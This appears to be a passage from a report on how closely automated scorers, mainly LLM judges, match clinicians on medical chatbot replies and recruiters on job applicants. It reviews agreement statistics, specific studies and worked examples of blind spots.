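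Nobody can run this analysis on HealthBench, because no physician marked the same case twice. If physicians contradicted themselves on 18% of repeats, two physicians with identical settled views would disagree 18% of the time, which would account for most of the 22.5% disagreement rate. The true rate of self-contradiction could be higher or lower. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-reading slides of atypical breast tissue repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In the hospital audit, asking clinicians to re-mark a hundred replies a few weeks later would take a few hours and give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is noise.

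### When more than one rating is defensible

A case may have no primary label, because a rater can find two labels equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the case lacks context or when the instructions leave a term such as "toxic" or "acceptable" vague.

When clinicians split 50–50 over whether a reply is acceptable, half may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't. Or all of them may think both marks are defensible, because nobody told them whether "acceptable" means safe or ideal, and each picked one. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices cannot distinguish these situations unless the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one mark fits. HealthBench also used forced choices, which may be one reason its physicians disagreed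 when context was missing.

The problem matters for choosing a scorer because people and LLM judges can break these ties differently. A judge could identify the same two marks as defensible as the clinicians do, but look inaccurate because it usually chooses "unacceptable" where they choose "acceptable". Another judge might look accurate because it breaks ties the way the clinicians do, even though it misjudges which replies are borderline.

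Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks, asking each judge both for a single label and for every label that could reasonably apply. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when judges were compared with people's single labels, the standard method. When the team allowed for several defensible labels and measured how often each judge would make the same filtering decision as people, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. In the conference version of the paper, which tested nine judges, the standard way of choosing a judge led to a performance loss of up to 31%.

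These results rest partly on simulation. The existing datasets contained only one label per person for each item, so the team had to assume how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When that rate was no higher than about 20% or 30%, the best standard measure worked nearly as well as the new one. On one task, the judges' own rates ranged from 10% to 53%, so a human rate above 20% or 30% is plausible, but an auditor would have to measure it.

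Measuring it takes fairly little work. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 cases recovered most of the benefit. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation, to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it, takes even less work. In the hospital audit, a "depends on facts not given" option would also show which replies need more context before anyone marks them.

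### Is matching another human good enough?

Developers often defend a scorer by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Zheng and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that LLM judges agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, as often as the humans agreed among themselves. OpenAI made a similar comparison for its HealthBench grader. The argument has some force, because no scorer can agree perfectly with people who disagree with one another. A hospital would let a second clinician take over from the first without expecting identical marks, so asking more of the scorer can look like a double standard.

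But the same agreement rate can come from very different errors. Suppose the first clinician passes 700 of the 1,000 replies and fails 300. The table compares a second clinician with two imaginary scorers, each of which disagrees with the first clinician on 200 replies. "Good" and "bad" refer to the first clinician's verdicts.

| | Bad replies passed | Good replies failed | Overall pass rate | Agreement | Kappa |
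|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clinician | 100 | 100 | 70% | 80% | 0.52 |
| Lenient scorer | 200 | 0 | 90% | 80% | 0.41 |
| Strict scorer | 0 | 200 | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |

The second clinician's errors cancel out, so the pass rate is unchanged. The lenient scorer passes two-thirds of the bad replies, which raises the pass rate by 20 points. Kappa is lower for the lenient scorer than for the second clinician, but it is higher for the strict scorer, even though the strict scorer puts the pass rate 20 points too low. An auditor who wants a pass rate has to look separately at how often bad replies pass and how often good replies fail.

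One-sided errors such as leniency are worse when a single scorer marks every reply, because they affect all the marks. In HealthBench, 186 physicians shared the marking, so one physician's leniency affected only a small part of the results.

Human agreement can also be a very easy standard to meet. In Pfohl and colleagues' study, two physicians gave the same answer about bias roughly 87% of the time, mostly because they both saw none. A program that never reported bias would have agreed with a physician 92% of the time. Correcting for chance would show that the program's agreement is uninformative, but the physicians' own agreement is then an alpha of only 0.09, which a scorer could match while missing most of what any physician flagged.

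Even where raters agree more, their agreement rate isn't an upper limit on how often a scorer can agree with them. If 80% of clinicians would pass each reply in a set, two randomly chosen clinicians agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a scorer that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen clinician 80% of the time. A scorer that agrees with a clinician only 68% of the time is therefore making errors that disagreement among clinicians doesn't account for.

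The majority of raters is sometimes wrong, which is a problem for any stricter standard that requires the scorer to match it. Pfohl and colleagues also had five physicians and five equity experts rate Med-PaLM 2's answers to nine questions about racial myths in medicine. One answer repeated the false belief that Black and white patients have skin of different thickness, but only one physician and one equity expert reported bias. Under a majority label, the answer counts as unbiased, and a scorer that correctly objected to it would lose marks.

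Raters in the minority may also have relevant experience that the others lack. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had been harassed, and members of groups historically at risk of harassment, were more likely to call a random online comment toxic. This does not prove that they judge comments better, but a majority vote discards their view without anyone checking whether they do.

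Counting an answer as biased whenever a single rater objects would be too crude. With three members of the public per answer, each reporting bias 43% of the time and almost independently, that rule would label about 80% of the answers biased. When only one rater objects, it would be better to send the answer to someone with the relevant expertise. A dermatologist, for example, could have quickly settled the question about skin thickness.

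## How closely do scorers match clinicians?

Most of the scorers that researchers have compared with clinicians are LLM judges, so an auditor who wants to use a reward model on clinical replies will find little evidence of how closely it matches clinicians' judgments.

Even LLM judges have been checked against experts inconsistently. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies, which used judges mainly for clinical decision support (54 studies), clinical documents such as discharge summaries (28), medical question answering (24) and communication, mostly with patients (22). Only five of the decision-support studies were mainly about safety and quality of care. The review compares 13 studies on raw agreement with experts, 10 on Cohen's kappa and 13 on correlation. That is at most 36 of the 134 studies, though others may have used different measures.

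| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

A median kappa of 0.78 is about twice the agreement among physicians on HealthBench, but the judges were doing different and often easier tasks. The 0.96 comes from a panel of four LLM judges that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Judges that checked 13,290 statements in hospital summaries against patients' records agreed with experts 89% of the time. For replies to people seeking counselling, where the rubric was more subjective, agreement was 73%. Published results may also overstate agreement, since teams have less reason to build a study on a judge that failed its check.

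How closely an LLM judge matches clinicians can depend as much on the reference it is compared with as on the choice of judge. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine in which an LLM judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert gets easier as the panel grows. If a judge matched each of three experts 45% of the time, independently, it would match at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³). An auditor who plans to report what most clinicians would say needs the 51% figure.

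### HealthBench and its physician baseline

HealthBench allows a fairer comparison because physicians and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, applied the same criteria to the same replies. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the judge against the physicians' marks.

GPT-4.1's macro-F1 is hard to interpret without the equivalent for physicians, which we can estimate from Borgohain and Mariathas's figures. Two physicians who each mark 77% of criteria as met and disagree on 22.5% of cases would have an F1 of about 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", for a macro-F1 of about 0.68. On this rough estimate, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician slightly better than another physician does.

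The result is less reassuring for an auditor looking for bad replies, because a judge that is "as good as a physician" can still disagree with a given physician on nearly half of the failures. If GPT-4.1 also marks 77% of criteria as met, a macro-F1 of 0.709 implies that it marks as met about 45% of the criteria that a given physician marked as unmet. A second physician would do so for about 49%. Many of those cases are presumably arguable, so 45% is not an error rate.

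In HealthBench, physicians also do part of the clinical thinking before the judge sees a criterion. A criterion might require the reply to tell the patient to call an ambulance. Almost anyone can check whether it does, but deciding that the patient needs an ambulance is harder, and physicians have already done that. High agreement on such a rubric shows that a judge can detect the required advice in a reply, but not that it could have worked out what advice to require.

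### Where the agreement is good

Several of the best results come from tasks in which clinicians have specified what the judge should look for. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge on an AI system's answers to real patients' questions about the period around surgery. The judge sorted the answers into the same four categories as the physician reviewers and agreed with them 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Its errors did not make its overall assessment of the system noticeably more lenient or harsher than the physicians'. In another study that Li and colleagues cite, a panel of three LLM judges agreed with experts 90% of the time on rubric items about the adequacy and safety of lung-cancer advice.

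Some evidence also supports using scorers on summaries of patient records. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* gave LLM judges the PDSQI-9, an instrument already validated for human raters of clinical summaries. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human raters. Adding the judge to the human panel, or replacing a human rater with it, did not significantly change the instrument's reliability. This is close to the test an auditor would want, because it measures how the results change when the scorer replaces a person.

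But a good result for one set of summaries doesn't apply to summaries in general. Li and colleagues also cite a pilot study by Vasilev and colleagues, in which LLM judges were poor at spotting invented facts, repetition and incoherence in clinical summaries. On some measures, the judges tracked expert opinion less closely than BERTScore, an older automatic measure of text similarity. The hospital would need evidence for its own combination of judge, rubric and type of document.

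### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Judges do much worse when the rubric is general and they have to supply the clinical knowledge themselves. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLM judges on answers that LLMs and local clinicians gave to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Each judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and understanding of the local context. The human ratings appear to come from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, in which six senior doctors were paid about $9.17 for each question-and-answer pair they rated.

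Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected mark was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, and the other four judges met it on three or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, so a hospital could get opposite impressions of the same chatbot by switching judges. No judge met the standard on potential for demographic bias, because nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect mark.

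This test compares only average marks, so a judge could pass it while disagreeing with the doctors about which answers were good, as long as the errors cancelled out. For individual answers, the average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges. The judges agreed with one another much more than with the doctors, so an auditor can't infer from agreement between several judges that clinicians would agree too.

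Two doctors with a kappa of 0.32 don't agree much either, and some of the doctors might well have failed the same equivalence test against their colleagues. Williams and colleagues included no Rwandan clinical guidelines or worked examples in the judges' prompts, and they expect that a fuller prompt might narrow the gap. The judges were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

Combining the judges helped only a little. A panel weighted to fit the clinicians' ratings passed on five criteria. An equally weighted panel passed on only one, which is worse than Claude alone. To benefit from a panel, an auditor therefore still has to collect enough clinicians' ratings to set the weights.

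Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of HealthBench, where by their account GPT-4.1 matched people on all 34 criteria. They suggest the rubrics are a likely reason for the difference. HealthBench tied its criteria to the individual case and asked only whether the reply met each one, whereas the Rwandan study asked for a mark out of five on broad qualities. HealthBench also compared the judge's marks with those of individual physicians, who often disagree, while Williams and colleagues required the judge's average to be close to the doctors' average. A judge that is consistently a little generous could do well on the HealthBench comparison and fail the Rwandan one.

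### When something is missing

A triage chatbot often has to work with incomplete information, and a safe reply asks for more or says what the answer depends on. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether LLM judges can recognise such replies. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the patient's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and collected replies from four chatbots. Four LLM judges then decided whether each reply had responded appropriately to the missing information or had answered with unjustified confidence. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, marked 50 of the replies without seeing which chatbot had written them or what the judges had decided.

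The four judges approved of between 66% and 84% of those replies. One independent clinician approved of 52% and the other 70%, and a majority of the three human raters approved of 54%. On average, the judges rated 24% of the replies overconfident, while the human majority rated 46% overconfident. An audit that relied on the judges would have reported roughly half as many unsafe replies as one that relied on the human majority.

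Whether the judges were too lenient depends on which clinician is right. Their average approval rate of 76% was 24 points above the stricter clinician's but only 6 points above the other's. Afrasyab's own marks helped decide the majority verdict, and the sample was small. The deletions were also crude. The 50 replies answered 33 different prompts, and Afrasyab counted 14 of those prompts as still answerable and 7 as administrative or rewriting tasks, which didn't really test caution.

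These artifacts don't seem to explain the leniency, though. Afrasyab concluded that 28 of the replies to clinical questions really were missing relevant information. On average, the judges approved 79% of these replies, while the two independent clinicians approved 68% and 46%. The gap was wider where the missing information mattered. The judges, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also newer and stronger than those in the Rwandan study.

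Judges also struggle when the omission is in the chatbot's reply. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three LLM judges (Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 mini) whether replies to patients were complete. For one dataset, clinicians had recorded what was missing from 540 replies about mental health and prenatal care, and how much harm each omission could do. A reply counted as incomplete if at least one omission could do more than mild harm, and 34% of the replies met that definition.

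On these replies, the judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to chance. DeLucia and colleagues also asked whether a judge could reduce clinicians' reading by flagging suspicious replies. To find 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of the set.

On the other dataset, which contained 1,281 HealthBench conversations, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.66. But the reference labels came from GPT-4.1, which had applied the clinicians' criteria to a ready-made answer. When the three judges used those criteria, their AUROC rose to 0.85–0.93. DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result from their main analysis as circular, because it measured LLMs' agreement with another LLM about how to apply a checklist. An auditor who sees high agreement with "clinician" labels should check whether a clinician made them.

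Better prompts affected how often the judges flagged replies more than how well they told good replies from bad. Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions raised GPT-5 mini's F1 for finding incomplete HealthBench replies from 0.76 to 0.83 but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. F1 rose because the model flagged more replies in a set where 77% were incomplete. In a hospital where most replies are fine, the extra flags would mostly be false alarms.

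Even when a judge and a clinician both labeled a reply incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician objected that the reply didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged that it didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia or when to seek help. The judges' false alarms were usually about something inessential, and when they missed an incomplete reply, they usually hadn't detected the gap at all.

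The reasons behind a judge's correct verdict may not matter for a simple pass rate. But the hospital will want to tell the chatbot's developer what to fix, and a list of the wrong omissions won't help with that. A judge that agrees with the clinician for different reasons may also disagree when the reply changes. If this reply had included the warning about weights, the clinician might have passed it, but the judge would presumably still have objected about pre-eclampsia.

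### One criterion at a time

An overall agreement figure can hide a judge's weakness on the criterion that matters most. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had six physicians score AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases. The physicians gave marks from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The researchers then tuned an LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by trying out many versions of its instructions for each criterion and keeping the one that best reproduced the physicians' marks. They checked the result on cases that had played no part in the tuning. Four of the criteria show how uneven the effect was:

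| Criterion | Average error with the best starting prompt | Average error with the best evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Tuning roughly halved the error on factual grounding but did not reduce it on safety. An error of about one point is large on a scale with only four marks. On the final conclusion, the judge did worse than a program that always answered 1.5, which could never be wrong by more than 1.5 points. The published errors include a penalty, apparently for cases where the judge gave no mark, so this comparison slightly overstates how badly it did. Physicians rated only a small sample, so the precise figures could easily change with more cases.

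Bokov and colleagues then used the tuned judge to score 3,040 reports, and it gave 48.8% of them full marks for safety. Its error on that criterion is too large for a hospital to conclude that physicians would consider about half of the reports fully safe. Its marks for management plans deserve more confidence.

Bokov and colleagues argue that researchers should validate a judge separately on every criterion, and they cite a much larger study in support. In that study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026, Shi and colleagues collected ratings from more than 400 physicians at several centres on real, anonymised cases. The physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Bokov and colleagues don't give the size or direction of the difference, so their account supports caution about using judges in place of physicians, but auditors can't use it to adjust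 a judge's marks.

### Urgent cases

The most important error for a scorer to catch in the hospital's triage chatbot is telling someone with an emergency to wait. There is little evidence on how well scorers catch it. Li and colleagues include triage among the 19 studies of diagnosis and screening, but they give no separate figure for how well judges assess urgency. The closest figure is a kappa of 0.67 for MedVAL, a judge that graded clinical risk in four classes. Risk is related to urgency, but a judge could accurately grade the risk posed by an error in a document and still misread advice about when to see a doctor.

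Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two LLM judges assess urgency, but on only four emergency cases. A physician reviewed only the replies on which the judges disagreed, so the study can't show how often the judges agreed on a wrong assessment.

It isn't clear which way such judges tend to err, so the hospital can't assume that its own is too lenient or too harsh without checking. A lenient judge would approve replies that send too few patients to care, and Afrasyab's results give some reason to worry about that. But GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors in Rwanda, and a judge that converts advice into fixed categories can make the advice look more dangerous than it is. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' judges, for example, put same-day advice in the "24–48 hours" category.

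An ordinary validation sample may not be able to settle the matter. Imagine that clinicians mark 150 of the hospital's replies and find 60 of them unacceptable. Fifty of those have routine faults, such as a confusing explanation, and ten tell a patient with an emergency to wait. The scorer catches all 50 routine faults and misses all ten dangerous replies:

| | Scorer passes | Scorer fails |
|---|---|---|
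| Clinicians pass | 90 | 0 |
| Clinicians fail for a routine fault | 0 | 50 |
| Clinicians fail for dangerous advice | 10 | 0 |

This scorer agrees with the clinicians 93% of the time and has a kappa of 0.86, almost the same as the judge of surgery questions, whose figures are among the best in the field. Nothing suggests that the real judge had such a blind spot, but its agreement rate and kappa alone couldn't rule one out. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because kappa counts a missed emergency and a missed stylistic fault as the same error.

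Reporting the dangerous replies separately would immediately reveal this scorer's failure. Ten dangerous replies would be too few to evaluate a less extreme scorer. If it caught eight of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even if it caught all ten, it might miss as many as three in ten in the long run. Sixteen versions of the same emergency would add less information than sixteen different emergencies, since a scorer that misjudges one version will probably misjudge the rest.

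The hospital could reasonably let a well-tested LLM judge check whether replies contradict the patient's record or include advice that clinicians have specified for the case. It has much less reason to trust a judge's unaided assessment of whether a reply is complete, suitably cautious or safe. For triage, the hospital should seek out many different emergencies for the validation sample and include replies that get them wrong. Clinicians should also read every reply to a patient who might need urgent care until testing shows that the scorer can catch the bad ones.

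## How closely do scorers match human raters in hiring?

Employers can check a hiring scorer against how their recruits turn out, a check that audits of a chatbot's advice usually lack. Researchers have compared hiring scorers with recruiters' ratings of the same applicants, past hiring decisions, and later job performance. A close match with one is weak evidence of a match with the others.

Suppose the health service is also recruiting for its telephone helpline and interviews four applicants. The recruiter gives polished speech twice as much weight as problem-solving. The scorer has learned to detect only polished speech, although only problem-solving matters on the job.

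| Applicant | Solves problems | Polished | Recruiter's rating | Scorer's mark | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | Good |
| B | No | Yes | 3 | 4 | Poor |
| C | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | Good |
| D | No | No | 1 | 1 | Poor |

The scorer's marks correlate 0.89 with the recruiter's ratings, which correlate 0.45 with performance (counting good as 1 and poor as 0). But the scorer's marks have zero correlation with performance, because the scorer copied the part of the recruiter's judgment that was unrelated to performance.

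Employers ultimately care about job performance, but they observe it only for people they hired, and they often measure it by asking supervisors, who can be biased. Past hiring decisions are easier to collect, but they depend on who else applied and on any prejudice among the people deciding.

### Scoring video interviews

In an automated video interview, applicants record answers to set questions and a scorer marks the recordings. The scorers in the main studies are trained engines like e-rater, not LLM judges or the usual kind of reward model.

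Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained automated scorers on 1,073 mock interviews with students and online workers. Graduate and undergraduate students watched the recordings and rated each person on five personality traits, and the scorers were trained to predict those ratings from the interviewees' words, voices and facial movements. The average correlation with the raters was 0.40 on interviews held back from training. It fell slightly, to 0.37, on a different set of interviews with different questions.

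Results differed widely between traits. The figure for extraversion was about 0.65 in both tests, helped by obvious cues such as how much and how loudly people talked. Emotional stability reached only 0.27, even on familiar questions.

Hickman and colleagues compared the engines with individual raters. In one of their three samples, the engines' agreement with the average of three raters was 0.41, and the agreement between single raters averaged 0.46. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the average of three ratings contains less noise than one person's rating and is easier to match. A fourth human rater would correlate with that average at about 0.58 (the square root of 0.46 × 0.72, where 0.72 is the reliability of the average), so the engines did a good deal worse than another student would have.

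The scores were also unstable. Ninety-nine students took the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average, and the engines' scores correlated 0.50 between the two occasions. The correlation for emotional stability was 0.23, far too low for an employer to reject anyone based on that score. The human ratings may not have measured the intended traits very well either. Raters' judgments of conscientiousness correlated only 0.09 with interviewees' self-descriptions, though either the raters or the interviewees could have been wrong.

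HireVue, which sells automated interviews, has reported closer agreement. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 engines built to score competencies such as adaptability and problem-solving. Four of the paper's five authors worked for HireVue. The engines used only transcripts of real job applicants' answers, and at least two of 30 trained raters rated each answer. The engines' scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. The averaged human ratings had a reliability of 0.66, so even a scorer that measured each answer's true quality perfectly would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.81.

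Liff and colleagues also tested the engines against job performance, and believed they were the first to do so for automated video interviews. Across 1,124 workers in five organisations, the scores correlated 0.24 with measures such as supervisors' ratings and customer satisfaction. In an earlier meta-analysis, the correlation for structured interviews rated by people was 0.32.

A scorer that agrees with raters does not necessarily predict performance. If human ratings correlate 0.32 with performance and a scorer correlates 0.66 with the ratings, the scorer's correlation with performance could be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.92. If all of its predictive value came from what it shared with the raters, the figure would be 0.66 × 0.32, or 0.21. The engines' observed correlation of 0.24 is close to that, which suggests that they learned some of what raters know about future performance and not much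 else. But the 0.32 comes from other interviews. Liff and colleagues had no human ratings for the workers in their performance tests, so they could not check whether recruiters would have predicted performance better.

The engines did not separate competencies well. The communication score correlated more strongly with the scores for other competencies (0.74) than with human ratings of communication. An employer who wants problem-solvers for a helpline could end up selecting partly for fluent speakers.

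### Did appearance influence the raters?

In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019), Leong, Roohr and colleagues at ETS tested whether raters were influenced by something other than the answers. They used 1,887 recorded answers from 254 people in simulated interviews for an office job, and classified each answer as above or below average by its mean rating from five people. Two other raters coded each interviewee's apparent gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness and accent, whether they had a facial stigma, and what the room and wall behind them looked like.

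A model given only details of each person's appearance and background, and nothing they said, had an F1 of 0.742 for identifying above-average answers. A neural network that analysed the recordings had an F1 of 0.727. Appearance and background therefore seem to have predicted the ratings as well as the interview did.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. A program that called every answer above average would have scored 0.675. The same people appeared in both the training and test data, with up to eight answers each. A flexible model could therefore have identified a person from their combination of details and used the results of their other answers to make its prediction. That would have worked well, because two in five people had all their answers on the same side of the average. A logistic regression, which is much less able to memorise combinations, scored 0.572, compared with 0.531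 for random guessing.

Leong and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave testing on new people to future work. They also note that some of the coded details might correlate with a quality relevant to the job. They cite older research that gives firmer grounds for concern, which found that interviewers tend to be less willing to hire people who are older, of a different race from themselves, or whom they find unattractive. The ETS data are compatible with such bias in the ratings but can't show how large it was.

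### LLM judges and résumés

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid using recruiters' ratings, which are a poor standard if recruiters are biased. For each of 186 real job advertisements, they had an LLM write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made a second version by removing one to three of those qualifications, or by adding one to three that the advertisement listed as desirable. One candidate in each pair has every qualification the other has and at least one more, so the right choice is known in advance.

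Nine LLM judges compared the pairs and could decline to choose. The table gives the share of pairs in which five of them picked the better candidate. The figures are ranges because Claude and Gemini each wrote a separate set of résumés, a precaution against judges that favour text from their own model.

| LLM judge | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
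| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most errors were refusals to choose. For the typical judge, only 7% of errors meant picking the worse candidate, so an employer could send most difficult cases to a person. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the task is easier than real screening, in which one applicant usually has more experience and another has better qualifications. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with real résumés from an online forum, accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average.

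Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used the same approach for 14 jobs in India. They wrote 210 résumés and had four LLM judges assess each one 20 times. They also asked 15 experts from the relevant professions to check the pairs, in which one candidate had deliberately been made better. On average, the experts agreed with the intended order 81% of the time.

The judges' marks out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications much better than their decisions to shortlist or reject. For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average mark from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time. The cutoff that best matched a judge's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 for one judge to 73 for two others, so an employer can't assume the same cutoff will work after changing models.

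Asking about individual qualifications did not reliably solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected a missing required qualification 87% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 did so only 26% of the time. The order of the résumés also affected direct comparisons. Two of the four judges chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

### LLM judges and interview answers

LLM judges can also disagree with each other about interview answers, though the evidence is thin. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine judges rate sample answers to ten common interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Of 4,600 ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire" and none was "No Hire". Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the judges, was 0.52.

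The study attributes the narrow range of ratings to a failure to use the full scale. But the ten answers came from a popular online interview guide, so they may have been similar in quality, which would also lower the alpha. The study also claims that identical answers received different ratings depending on the question, but its design can't show this because each question had its own answer.

GPT-5.4-pro rated the answer about a conflict with a colleague "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated it "Leaning Hire" every time. No recruiter rated the answers, so the study doesn't show which model was closer to human judgment. An employer who switched between the two would still change which candidates advanced.

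### Comparing judges with recruiters

None of these tests shows whether an LLM judge would choose the same applicants as a recruiter. Other studies have compared LLM judges with people. For example, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2025) correlated LLM judges' résumé ratings with people's, but a correlation alone doesn't show why the ratings differ.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash as an LLM judge to score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. The researchers work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. Because the attributes varied independently, they could estimate how much each one affected the score. A simple weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores. Too little experience and the lack of a track record on the platform lowered scores the most.

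Names that suggested a gender or ethnicity had little effect on average, but the weight given to some qualifications differed between groups. Hoffmann and colleagues propose giving recruiters the same profiles to see whether they use similar weights. For the helpline, that comparison would show whether the scorer rewarded polish more than recruiters did, even if the overall correlation was high.

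### Predicting past hiring decisions

Eightfold sells Match Score, a scorer trained on hiring records. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), all Eightfold employees, compared it with nine LLM judges on about 10,000 real applications. They counted applicants as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Match Score distinguished successful from unsuccessful applicants with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the best LLM judges.

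The study also reports impact ratios, which are used in legal bias audits. An impact ratio is the lowest group pass rate divided by the highest. Across racial groups, it was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.64 and 0.81 for the LLM judges.

These results come from a vendor testing its own product. The comparison favoured that product, because Match Score was trained on earlier hiring records, whereas the LLM judges had only a general prompt. Applicants counted as successful if an employer advanced them, which may have little to do with how well they would have done the job.

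The paper also doesn't say whether recruiters had seen Match Score before they decided. If they had, the score could have influenced the decisions it was meant to predict. In the extreme case, if recruiters interviewed everyone above a certain score and nobody below it, the scorer would have a perfect AUROC even if the scores were random.

An independent team could settle much of this with applications from employers who made their decisions without seeing any scores. It would also need to train some LLM judges on the same earlier records, to separate the benefit of the data from the benefit of the product. To show that Match Score finds better workers, someone would have to track how recruits perform in the job, including some with low scores.

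### Is a scorer fairer than the people it copies?

Automated interviews can make hiring more consistent, which helps applicants who would otherwise depend on which recruiter was on duty. Supporters often argue that they also make hiring fairer, and in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, Hickman describes them as potentially "an objective, consistent method for evaluating candidates". But Hickman and colleagues also warn that their engines may have transferred so well to new interviews partly because raters share stereotypes about appearance.

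Averaging ratings from more recruiters helps cancel out their individual biases, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them hold. Suppose three recruiters rate applicants for the helpline, and they deduct 0, 0.5 and 1 point from anyone with a regional accent. If one recruiter rates each applicant, the penalty depends on which recruiter the applicant gets. A scorer that can detect the accent and learns from the average rating will deduct half a point from every such applicant, which makes the penalty consistent but no smaller on average. If one recruiter had instead deducted half a point, another had added half a point and the third had done neither, their biases would have cancelled out.

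A scorer can only reproduce such a penalty if its input reveals who belongs to the group. Transcripts leave out accents and faces, so a scorer that uses them couldn't distinguish much of a penalty for either from random noise. Word choice can still serve as a proxy, since vocabulary varies with age and background. The ETS study offers a little evidence that bias in ratings doesn't always carry over to the scorer. The predictions of the neural network trained on those ratings hardly matched any of the coded personal details, with a kappa of at most 0.04. However, this crude test would miss a bias that depended on several details at once.

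The most relevant figures on group differences come from HireVue's study, in which Liff and colleagues express the gaps in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small. Across their comparisons by gender, race and age, the average gap was −0.02 for the human raters and −0.01 for the engines. On the training interviews, no engine had a gap larger than 0.14. The engines' scores were thus about as even across groups as the raters' scores, or slightly more so, but the raters' scores contained little bias for the engines to learn.

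The study also does not establish that averaging produced the result, because HireVue had trained its raters extensively and made sure that at least one man and one woman rated each answer. HireVue penalised the engines during training for producing group gaps, which makes groups' average scores more equal but does not ensure that scores are equally accurate for each group. Software guessed the applicants' gender, race and age from video stills, and none of the 30 raters was Black. If one group of applicants had given better answers, a prejudice shared by all the raters could have lowered that group's ratings without leaving a visible gap.

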